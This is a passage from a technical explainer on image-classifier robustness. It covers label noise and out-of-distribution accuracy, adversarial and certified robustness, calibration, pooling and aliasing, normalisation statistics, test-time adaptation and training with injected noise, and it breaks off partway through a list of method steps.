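The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can even become negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region predicted the label. They corrupted each training label with probability 0.5, which is far more label noise than most real datasets have. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution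 accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels.

Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by giving weight to irrelevant features, and a shift in those features then causes errors. They prove a version of this for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose it uses $k$ irrelevant features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and its score for any image in the positive class is at most $C$. Let $a$ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, and let $s$ be the spread of the shift in each feature. If $C \le \tau a k$, the chance that the shift changes the classifier's answer is at least

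$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau a - C/k)^2}{2 s^2 M^2}\right)$$

With $\tau = M = s = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $C = 25$, this is 19% for 60 irrelevant features and 96% for 100. In their simulations, adding training data with noisy labels raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise. The theorem assumes a shift that opposes the learned weights on average, so it shows how a reversal can happen but does not estimate how often.

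### Attacks and certificates

The accuracy line also can't be used to predict the effect of a change that someone chooses after seeing the network. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. No tester can try every perturbation, so testers estimate robust accuracy with an attack, which searches for perturbations that cause errors. The errors it finds are real, but it may miss others, so the estimate is either correct or too high.

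In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to make estimates of robustness more reliable. It combines two versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the model's developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

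RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test, so every entry is tested with the same attack under the same limit. For CIFAR-10, the main limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, in L-infinity. RobustBench excludes networks that add random noise while classifying or whose gradients are zero, because a standard attack may fail on them even if they are not robust. Passing AutoAttack does not prove that a network can withstand an attack designed for its particular defence.

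Certified robust accuracy counts only the correctly classified images for which a method proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. The proof may use a bound on how fast the network's scores can change. Certified accuracy can be lower than true robust accuracy, because the method may fail to certify some robust images. Suppose a network is tested on 10,000 images. It misclassifies 4,000 of them either before or after an attack, and a certificate covers 4,500 others. The true robust accuracy on the test set is then between 45% and 60%, because the remaining 1,500 images are undecided. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof could raise the lower one.

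A certificate can give a false impression of safety because it covers only perturbations within the stated norm and size. For example, a certificate for changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value does not cover shifting a photograph one pixel to the left. Some certificates also rely on random sampling, so they hold only with a stated probability.

A training method can also make a network more stable under ordinary changes without protecting it from strong attacks. Adversarial Logit Pairing was designed to resist attacks but failed against stronger ones, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with it lowered the mean flip probability by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images.

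### Confidence under shift

A network that makes more errors after a shift would be less dangerous if its confidence fell too. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on 600 of 1,000 clear images and gets 90% of those right. It is 70% confident on the other 400 and gets 60% right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. In fog, it is 95% confident on 500 images but gets 65% right, and 70% confident on the other 500 but gets 40% right. The error rises to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30.

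In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration generally worsened as corruptions became more severe, and that good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration under shift. The blood-cell classifiers that Sharma and Tapadiva tested were also well calibrated on clean images but not under shift.

A classifier can have a low calibration error without being useful. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer with 10% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The Brier score avoids this problem by comparing all the class probabilities with the true label. One version adds up the squared differences and halves the total, so the worst possible score is 1. If a classifier gives softmax values of 62% for cat and 38% for dog, its score is about 0.14 when the image shows a cat and 0.38 when it shows a dog.

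### Curves in place of single scores

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, base a robustness measure on this score for classifiers and on the mean squared error for networks that predict a number. They add Gaussian noise to the test inputs and look for the smallest error level $\theta$ that the network stays within with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

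$$\rho(\sigma, \alpha) = \min \theta \quad \text{such that} \quad P(\mathrm{MSE}_\epsilon \le \theta) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 makes $\theta$ an error level that 95% of noisy trials should stay within. Repeated random sampling estimates $\theta$ without access to the network's internals. The robustness curve plots $\theta$, divided by the error without noise, against the noise level $\sigma$, measured in multiples of each input feature's standard deviation. For a small MNIST network, the curve reached 2, meaning twice the original error, at a noise level of 0.15 when every pixel could change and at 0.46 when each pixel had a 25% chance of changing.

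Dividing by the original error can make the more accurate of two networks look more fragile. Without noise, the MNIST network had a Brier score of 0.0137, which could grow up to 73-fold, while a network for diagnosing heart disease had a score of 0.106, which could grow at most about ninefold.

Levene and Harris also fit each curve with an S-shaped function, rescale its height to run from 0 to 1, and compute an index from how often it lies below the others. The index was highest, at 0.99, for a network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year, although its error doubled at a noise level of 0.055. The heart-disease network scored 0.28, but its error had not quite doubled at a noise level of 1. Rescaling removes the size of the increase in error, so the index reflects where along the noise range most of the increase occurs. The original curves seem more useful than the index. The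 evidence so far comes only from small feedforward networks on five datasets.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, apply the idea of a curve to more realistic changes such as snow. They generate images with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures from text. For each ImageNet class and each change, they train a small set of additional parameters, called a LoRA adapter, that captures the difference between, say, "dog" and "dog in heavy snow". Adding these to the original parameters with an adjustable strength $s$ gives a slider:

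$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

The first quarter of the generation process fixes most of the picture's layout. The adapter is off during that quarter, so the dog stays the same as snow gradually covers it. The published dataset has 192,168 images, with 14 changes (eight of style and six of weather) applied to 100 classes.

A strong slider can destroy the object, so Dünkel and colleagues filter out images that no longer show their class. On human-labelled images, their filter removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. The good images that are removed tend to be the difficult ones, so losing many of them makes classifiers look more robust than they are.

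A slider also lets researchers record an image's failure point, the smallest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but in the cartoon style many occurred at a strength of about 1.5, perhaps because "comic book" is an ImageNet class. Rankings also changed with severity. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low strength but worse at high strength, a change that an average over severities would hide.

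Generated snow may still differ from real snow. Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 was more accurate on their generated weather images than on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by type of change. They suggest this is because the real photographs also differ in quality and size, which is plausible, but the generated weather may also be easier for the model. They acknowledge that biases in the image generator can cause failures unrelated to the intended change.

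### What a good score can hide

A test stops distinguishing between models when their scores are close to perfect, as happened with the blood-cell encoders on their source dataset. Wrong labels also make up a larger share of the remaining errors. The networks tested in *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) have not yet reached that point on ImageNet-C. The paper's strongest listed baseline, a ConvNeXt trained with modern methods, had an mCE of 53.6%.

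Overlap between training and test data is harder to detect. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images and found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets, with little effect on accuracy. But a search for copies does not show whether the training data contains the same kinds of images as the test set. ImageNet-R, for example, is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs but may not be for CLIP, whose training images from the internet very likely include many cartoons and paintings.

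Data augmentation can also create overlap if the random changes made in training resemble the test corruptions. In 2021, to check for this, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄, a set of corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues report cases where results on the two sets differ. Their training method favours internal features that change little under corruption. It lowered the mCE of a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image, from 72.8% to 68.1% on ImageNet-C, but raised it from 74.8% to 75.4% on ImageNet-C̄. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points, so the gain on ImageNet-C did not come from better clean performance.

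Simulated corruptions may also differ from the faults of a real camera. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses blur as an example. Defocus depends on the lens and the distance to each object, motion blur on movement while the shutter is open, and image-processing software may smooth the whole image evenly. All three look like blur but affect different parts of an image and get worse for different reasons. Becker and colleagues warn that an object detector that withstands simulated Gaussian blur may still fail on other kinds.

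Severity numbers are not comparable either. Two widely used programs each offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but the same level produces a different amount of blur in each. Becker and colleagues propose measuring the difference between the clean and altered images directly, using pixel differences, changes in local structure, and distances between features computed by a trained network. By these measures, the steps between ImageNet-C's severity levels are uneven, and for some corruptions a higher level does not always produce a larger change.

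The COCO-Degradation benchmark applies 59 kinds of damage to 5,000 photographs. Sixteen of these kinds are modelled on camera or system failures, but they are still simulated by programs that alter clean photographs.

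## Layers that filter, pool or rescale noise

Independent pixel noise is simple enough to follow through a layer by hand. Suppose every value in a flat grey patch moves by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, independently of the others. A layer that computes a weighted sum of $n$ of these values, with weights $w_i$, then outputs noise with variance

$$s^2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2$$

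because the variances of independent amounts add up, and a weight multiplies a variance by its own square. Average pooling over four values uses four weights of 1/4. The squares add up to 1/4, so the standard deviation falls to $s/2$. The noise still averages zero, so the output has no bias.

Max pooling, by contrast, biases the output upward. If all four values were equal before the noise, it selects the one that the noise raised most. With two values, the larger is their average plus half the distance between them, and that half-distance averages $0.56s$. With four, the bias is about $1.03s$. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculated the errors for larger windows.

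| Window | Mean squared error of the average | Bias of the maximum | Mean squared error of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | $0.25s^2$ | $1.03s$ | $1.55s^2$ |
| 3 × 3 | $0.11s^2$ | $1.49s$ | $2.56s^2$ |
| 4 × 4 | $0.06s^2$ | $1.77s$ | $3.41s^2$ |
| 6 × 6 | $0.03s^2$ | $2.12s$ | $4.72s^2$ |

The bias depends on the image, so a later layer cannot remove it by subtracting a constant. If one value in the window exceeds the others by $5s$, noise almost never changes which value is largest, and the bias nearly vanishes. The output of a flat window next to it still rises by $1.03s$ on average. Noise therefore shrinks the difference between the two outputs from $5s$ to about $4s$, reducing the contrast between a strong feature and an empty background.

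### What smoothing removes

By the same formula, wide smoothing filters damp noise. A filter whose $n$ weights add up to one leaves a flat patch unchanged, and the sum of the squared weights is smallest, at $1/n$, when they are all equal. A $k \times k$ average therefore reduces the noise to $s/k$, or $s/7$ for a filter the size of ResNet-50's first kernel. A large kernel damps noise only if training gives it smooth weights. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, with weights of $+1$ and $-1$, increases the noise to $1.41s$.

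Smoothing also removes detail. Suppose a bright region of height $h$ fills a 2 × 2 window. Averaging keeps $h$ and halves the noise from $s$ to $s/2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio doubles. If the bright region is a single pixel, averaging reduces its height to $h/4$ and the noise to $s/2$, so the ratio halves. A checkerboard of one-pixel squares becomes uniform grey. Average pooling therefore works well when the label depends on structures wider than the window, and poorly when it depends on thin lines or fine texture.

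The cancellation also requires the noise to have random signs. An attacker who raises all four values by 0.01 raises both their average and their maximum by 0.01. Averaging therefore gives no protection under an L-infinity limit, although it does help under an L2 limit, because a change to the four values moves their average by at most half the change's L2 norm.

### Filtering before a map shrinks

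Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps several times by keeping only every second value in each direction. If a row alternates between +1 and −1, this leaves a row of +1s, or a row of −1s if the image shifts by one pixel. The fine pattern becomes a flat one whose value depends on the object's exact position. This effect, called aliasing, occurs because a row of samples can represent only patterns with at least two samples per cycle, and any finer pattern reappears as a coarser one.

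Independent noise contains fine and coarse patterns in equal strength. Subsampling alone leaves the noise level of each remaining value at $s$, because the fine patterns appear as coarse ones in the smaller map. The standard remedy in signal processing is a low-pass filter, applied before subsampling, that removes patterns too fine for the smaller map.

Zhang (2019) showed in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* how to add such a filter while keeping max pooling. Max pooling computes a maximum at every position and then subsamples, and the blur goes between these two steps. For example, if the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 repeats at the edges, ordinary max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one pixel it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur that weights three neighbours by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, so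 the largest difference between them falls from 1 to 0.25.

On ImageNet, Zhang's filters raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, although he had expected the loss of detail to reduce it. With the widest filter, mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.4% to 73.4%, and on ImageNet-P the network's prediction changed at 6.9% of the steps instead of 7.9%. Errors fell most on noisy and pixelated images, as the theory predicts, but they also fell on some blurred images.

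In 2021 Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that a network needs blur filters only where it cannot learn them. ResNet-50's first kernel is 7 × 7 and can learn to blur, but some of its bypass connections subsample after a 1 × 1 convolution, which cannot blur because it processes one position at a time. Blurring those connections raised clean accuracy from 76.5% to about 77.1%, while blurring around every convolution lowered it by up to 15 points. With filters in selected places, mean corruption error (mCE) was 70.0%, compared with 76.7% for the published ResNet-50 and 73.4% for Zhang's version. Clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.5%.

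These figures probably overstate what the filters did. Vasconcelos and colleagues' own unfiltered network already had a clean error of 23.5%. The largest improvement over the published model was in fog, where corruption error fell from 66% to 50%, and fog mostly affects coarse patterns. They argue that aliasing spreads fine detail across all scales, so removing it can help everywhere, but a different training procedure could have the same effect. In a closer comparison, between two of their networks that shared data augmentation and a smooth activation function, the filters lowered mCE from 66.9% to 64.9%.

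Kim and colleagues found that using average pooling in every downsampling step of a ResNet made it only marginally more robust to noise than using it near the input alone. Changes to the training data have improved ResNet robustness much more than filters did. By 2020, a ResNet-50 trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 53.6%.

### Fixed filters modelled on early vision

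A developer can also fix the first layer's weights by hand, for example as Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a pattern of stripes that fades out from its centre. It responds to edges of one width and direction, much as some neurons in the primary visual cortex do. Because it passes only a narrow band of patterns, it blocks most of the power of independent noise, but unlike an average, it keeps edges of the chosen width.

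The best-known test is VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It places a fixed bank of Gabor filters, followed by random noise, in front of an ordinary network. They reported large gains under attack and smaller ones on common corruptions, along with some loss of clean accuracy. Because the model also adds noise, it is hard to attribute these gains to the filters. The results under attack are also in doubt, since Hoak and colleagues found that standard attacks could not run properly on models with first layers of this type. Gabor filters could plausibly defend against ordinary noise, but there is little evidence that they do.

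### A comparison of 1,174 pretrained models

Kim and colleagues studied which design choices make a network resistant to Gaussian noise. They measured the ImageNet accuracy of all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public library of vision networks, before and after adding strong noise, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.44 of the full brightness range. They ranked the models by accuracy in both conditions and looked for features shared by those that rose in the ranking when noise was added. For each of four patterns, they also proved a theorem and ran an experiment.

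| Choice that helped | Theorem | Experiment that changed this part |
|---|---|---|
| Larger first-layer kernel | For smoothing kernels of width $k$, noise energy is at most a constant divided by $k^2$ | ResNet-50 trained with different kernel sizes |
| Smaller input image | Filtering and then shrinking by a factor $r$ leaves noise energy per pixel of at most a constant divided by $r^2$ | ResNet-50 trained at different resolutions |
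| Average instead of max pooling | The average has no bias, and its noise variance falls with the number of values | Three ResNets trained with different pooling |
| Larger divisor when normalising the input | The bound on the network's response is inversely proportional to the divisor | Vision transformers fine-tuned with different divisors |

The rankings are correlations across finished networks, usually with one training run per design, and Kim and colleagues did not control how the networks were trained. The experiments in the last column are better evidence. For the first three rows, the team trained networks from scratch on five small datasets (pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars), repeated each run with five random seeds, and added noise only at test time.

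### Kernel size and resolution

The first theorem extends the calculation for a $k \times k$ average to any kernel that suppresses fine patterns strongly enough. Doubling the kernel's width cuts the noise energy to a quarter. Kim and colleagues checked that averaging and Gaussian kernels meet this condition, but a trained network may learn a different kind of kernel. A vision transformer of the common "base" size turns each 16 × 16 colour patch, which holds 768 numbers, into a vector of 768 numbers, so its first layer could keep every detail and all of the noise. A 32 × 32 patch holds 3,072 numbers, so the layer has to discard some information, but not necessarily the noise.

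The pretrained transformers give little support to larger patches. These three have the same size, resolution and type of training.

| Patch width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise | Drop (points) | Rank, clean to noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 145 to 118 |
| 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 257 to 192 |
| 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 719 to 392 |

The model with the largest patches climbed 327 places in rank, yet it lost the most accuracy and was the least accurate in noise. Kim and colleagues defend rank change as a measure of how many other models decline faster than a given model. But a model that starts in 719th place has far more room to rise than one that starts in 145th, because many more models are ranked above it. In all seven of their main comparisons between patch widths 16 and 32, the model with larger patches was less accurate in noise, and it lost less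 accuracy in only four. This evidence does not support choosing larger patches for accuracy on noisy images.

In experiments with ResNet-50, larger first-layer kernels raised accuracy on noisy images, and errors tended to fall with the square of the kernel size. This result may not hold for transformers, which cut the image into separate patches instead of sliding a kernel across overlapping positions.

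There is stronger evidence that smaller inputs reduce the accuracy lost to noise. In twelve pairs of transformers, with one model trained at 224 or 256 pixels and the other at 384, the lower-resolution model always had lower clean accuracy but lost less accuracy in noise. In nine pairs it was also more accurate in noise. In one of these, accuracy in noise was 60.9% at 224 pixels and 54.9% at 384. The results of the ResNet-50 experiments were consistent with this.

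According to the second theorem, filtering and shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel. This applies only to noise that is present before the image shrinks. If a small sensor produces a noisy 224-pixel image, the noise stays at full strength because no shrinking step averages it out.

### Pooling, tested alone

The clearest result comes from Kim and colleagues, who replaced the max pooling layer near the input of ResNet-50 with average pooling or with a layer that keeps the value at one fixed position in each window. The table shows accuracy on noisy test images.

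| Dataset | Maximum | One fixed value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Everyday objects | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling also ranked first on all five datasets in two other ResNets, with gains ranging from less than a point on birds to almost 16 points on aircraft. In ResNet-50-D, a variant that starts with three small convolutions, average pooling lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points on pets, birds and cars, and raised it by about a point on the other two datasets.

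The theory predicts the best pooling method but not the full ranking. Keeping one fixed value has a mean squared error of $s^2$, which is lower than the maximum's $1.55s^2$ in a flat 2 × 2 window. But max pooling was more accurate on three of the five datasets with one ResNet, and on four of the five with each of the other two. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the noise in the pooled values, plausibly because the maximum preserves strong features that a fixed choice often misses.

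Pooling deeper in the network seems to matter less than Kim and colleagues suggest. They attribute the differences between four ResNet variants mainly to whether the later blocks average their feature maps before shrinking them. Variants C and D differ only in that respect, and on aircraft images averaging raised accuracy under noise from 26.1% to 30.4%. But the width of the first layers made a much larger difference on those images. Variant S, which differs from C only in having twice as many channels in those layers, scored 5.5%.

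### The scale of the input

Before an image enters a network, the program usually subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. Many ordinary vision transformers divide by 0.5, whereas CLIP divides by about 0.27, so the same noise is almost twice as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. If the rest of the network can magnify a change by at most a factor $L$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest divisor, then for a perturbation $\eta$

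$$\|F(x+\eta) - F(x)\|_2 \le \frac{L}{\sigma_{\min}}\,\|\eta\|_2$$

For equal $L$, the bound is 1.91 times larger with CLIP's constants. Kim and colleagues consider this the main reason CLIP models are less robust to noise than transformers trained on labelled images.

The assumption of equal $L$ is doubtful. Dividing by a smaller number scales up the image and the noise equally, and a first layer with weights half as large would cancel the effect exactly. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is therefore more informative than the bound. They fine-tuned several transformers on the pet photographs with three sets of constants and tested them on noisy images.

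| Pretraining | Divisor about 0.27 (CLIP) | Divisor 0.5 | Divisor about 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, by OpenAI | 70.2% | 77.3% | 58.4% |
| CLIP, on the LAION-2B image-text pairs | 54.0% | 75.6% | 51.4% |
| Labelled images, ImageNet | 88.2% | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| Labelled images, larger ImageNet-21k | 91.9% | 92.6% | 92.0% |

Changing the constants improved the CLIP models by up to 21.6 points. It changed the other two models by about a point or less, although the bound changed by the same factor. With identical constants of about 0.27, the model pretrained on ImageNet was still 18 points more accurate in noise than OpenAI's. The constants therefore cannot be the main difference between the two groups. Kim and colleagues also swapped individual blocks of weights between a CLIP model and an ordinary one, but this helped less than changing the constants. That result does not rule out pretraining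 as the cause, because a single transplanted block has to work with eleven others that were not trained with it.

All of these experiments use Gaussian noise. Kim and colleagues extend some of the theory to other kinds of noise, but they say they did not test weather, adversarial perturbations or the faults of particular sensors.

### When stored statistics no longer fit

Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network much as input normalisation rescales the input, but its constants are measured during training instead of fixed in advance. For each channel, the layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, it computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch. After training, it normally uses stored averages over the training data, so that the output for one image does not depend on the others in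 its batch.

These stored statistics no longer match the channel's values when the inputs change. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and a ReLU follows the normalisation. On clean images, about half the normalised values are above zero and pass through. If fog halves every value in the channel, the mean falls to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5. Normalising with the stored statistics then gives a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ReLU sets almost 98% of the values to zero. Statistics computed on the foggy images would bring the mean back to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the next layer would receive the inputs it was trained on.

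Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this repair on ImageNet-C. It needs no labels and no retraining. Because a small batch gives unreliable statistics, they mixed the stored mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ test images, and did the same for the variance:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

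The stored statistics count as $N$ images, so with $N = 16$ and one test image, the test image gets a weight of 1/17.

| Images used to adapt ResNet-50 | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| 1 | 71.4% |
| 8 | 65.0% |
| 50,000 | 62.2% |

This gain of 14.5 points is more than twice the difference between the published ResNet-50 and the filtered version of Vasconcelos and colleagues. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently reported a similar result, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. They found that about 32 images are enough for a large improvement. The method also improved networks that strong data augmentation had already made more robust, lowering the mCE of the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6% to 45.4%.

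The comparison with ordinary mCE scores is not quite fair, however, because the adapted network sees a batch of images that all have the same corruption at the same severity, while the standard test allows only one image at a time. A camera in a long snowstorm can supply such a batch, but a website that receives photographs from thousands of people cannot.

### When adaptation does harm

Small batches are the simplest problem. When Schneider and colleagues ignored the stored statistics ($N = 0$), the adapted ResNet-50 needed a batch of about eight images to outperform the unadapted network. With fewer images, errors in the estimated mean and variance did more damage than the corruption had.

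For batch normalisation, a batch dominated by one class is a worse problem than a small batch, because adding more images with the same class mix does not help. Suppose a channel outputs 4 for dogs and 0 for trucks. In a balanced batch the mean and standard deviation are both 2, so dogs become +1 and trucks −1. In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 4, so every dog becomes 0, halfway between the two classes, and the evidence that it is a dog is lost. The blood-cell classifiers of Sharma and Tapadiva had the same problem when most cells in a batch were neutrophils.

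Batches with an uneven mix of classes are common in practice. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that consecutive frames from a car's camera mostly show the same kinds of object. A batch may also mix conditions, such as the last frames in a tunnel and the first in daylight, and a single mean then fits neither condition. The methods they survey compute statistics for each image separately, keep a memory with equal numbers of examples from each predicted class, or update the statistics slowly. Each method adds settings that a developer has to choose without labels.

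Some methods also train the layer's scale and shift on the test images. TENT, the best-known example, adjusts them to make the network's predictions more confident, but the predictions may not become more accurate. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that TENT roughly tripled a classifier's calibration error on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The training objective causes this harm, not the re-estimation of the statistics.

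Adaptation also helps newer networks less. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet. When the network was trained on ImageNet alone, adaptation lowered its mCE from 66.6% to 56.7%. A version pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images stayed at about 51.7% with or without adaptation, and a larger pretrained version got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance within each image, so they have no stored statistics to replace. Such networks can still be vulnerable to corruption. ResNet-50 trained with group normalisation, which also works within one image, had an mCE of 72.4%, better than the ordinary version without adaptation but ten points worse than the adapted one.

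## Layers that add random noise

Filters and pooling layers reduce the noise already in an image. A layer can also add noise during training, drawing a new random amount for each of its values every time an image passes through. The later layers then have to classify the image correctly despite the noise.

### Why noise pushes the boundary away

Suppose a layer turns an image into a list of values $h$, and the later layers separate cats from dogs with a boundary that is flat near $h$. The layer then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value. If $h$ lies $0.5\sigma$ from the boundary, the noise moves it to the wrong side 31% of the time. At a distance of $2\sigma$, this happens only 2.3% of the time.

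Without noise, training can lower the loss on a correctly classified image just by scaling up the scores, which leaves the boundary where it was. With noise, larger scores also make the network confidently wrong about any noisy copies of $h$ on the wrong side of the boundary, and these mistakes have a very large loss. Moving the boundary away from $h$ avoids them. But if the noise is wider than the gap between the cats and the dogs, their clouds of noisy copies overlap and no boundary can avoid both.

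For small noise, a Taylor expansion shows what training with noise adds to the loss. The noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero, so the first-order term averages to zero. In the second-order term, products of different components also average to zero, and each squared component averages $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(h+\epsilon) \;\approx\; \ell(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_i^2} \;\approx\; \ell(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J^\top H J\big)$$

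The matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every score with respect to every value in $h$, and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The last step applies the chain rule and drops the term that contains the curvature of the scores. In a ReLU network, that term is zero except where the network switches from one linear piece to another.

With two classes, let $m$ be the correct class's score minus the other score, and $p$ the softmax value of the correct class. The added term is then

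$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_h m\|^2$$

If $p = 0.62$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and the gradient has length 3, the noise adds about 0.04 to the loss. Halving the gradient's length cuts this to about 0.01. With the original gradient and $p = 0.99$, the noise adds only 0.002. Small noise therefore mostly affects training on images that the network is unsure about.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this penalty for noise on the input. With squared error as the loss, he showed that the curvature term averages to zero at the optimum if the noise is small, the data plentiful and the network flexible. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the result to noise in every layer except the last. They also trained networks with the penalty in place of the noise, and the test loss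 was almost the same throughout training. In their six-layer networks, the penalty was larger than the terms the formula leaves out, but they checked this only at the start of training.

### From the layer back to the image

A boundary far from $h$ is useful only if small changes to the image also cause small changes to $h$. To first order, a bound that Camuto and colleagues cite puts the input margin (the smallest change to the image that flips the answer) at no less than

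$$\frac{\text{score margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J_0\|_F}$$

where $\|J_0\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squared sensitivities of all the scores to all the pixel values. With a score margin of 0.5 and $\|J_0\|_F = 2$, this gives 0.18, and halving the sensitivity doubles it to 0.35. In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, Camuto and colleagues found that noise in all layers reduced this sensitivity more than noise on the input alone.

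Training can also reduce the penalty without making the network less sensitive to its input. If the earlier layers multiply $h$ by ten and the next layer divides by ten, every image gets the same scores as before, but the injected noise has a tenth of the effect.

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) injected Gaussian noise into one layer at a time to measure how much each layer could tolerate. They wanted to run networks on analogue chips, which save energy but compute imprecisely. They defined a layer's tolerance as the noise level at which accuracy falls halfway from its maximum to the level of guessing. In a small convolutional network with batch normalisation, training with noise made the average weights 13 to 51 times as large as in networks whose weights they limited to the range from −1 to 1. Large weights make the signal stronger relative to the noise, and batch normalisation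 then brings the values back to a standard size for the next layer. Without batch normalisation, the average weights were only 0.6 to 1.7 times as large as in the limited networks, and the network tolerated less noise overall.

Some layers tolerated noise considerably better than others. With batch normalisation, the first and last layers were more fragile than the convolutional and fully connected layers between them. Without it, the pattern was less regular, and the last two layers were unusually tolerant. Borras and colleagues attribute this tolerance partly to the small number of outputs, which means there are fewer values for noise to disturb.

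Some layers withstood noise that multiplies each value instead of adding to it, even at a standard deviation of $10^{10}$, with a loss of no more than 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their values had split into two groups, one near zero and one far from it. Zero times any random number is still zero, so the later layers could use which values were zero and ignore the rest of the information. Robustness to this artificial disturbance is little evidence that a network is robust to fog.

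*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes a related limitation. Among several ways to prepare a network for noisy chips, training with noise worked best, but only when the training noise resembled the noise in use. A change in a chip's temperature can be enough to make the two differ too much.

### Noise shaped like the expected disturbance

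If the match matters, a developer could shape the noise to resemble the changes that the network will meet. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested this idea, which they took from the correlated variability of neurons in the visual cortex. Their main network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and it classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The method has five steps:

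1. Train the network as usual.
2. Run each training image through it twice, clean and modified (blurred, for example), and record how the values in the second convolutional layer change.
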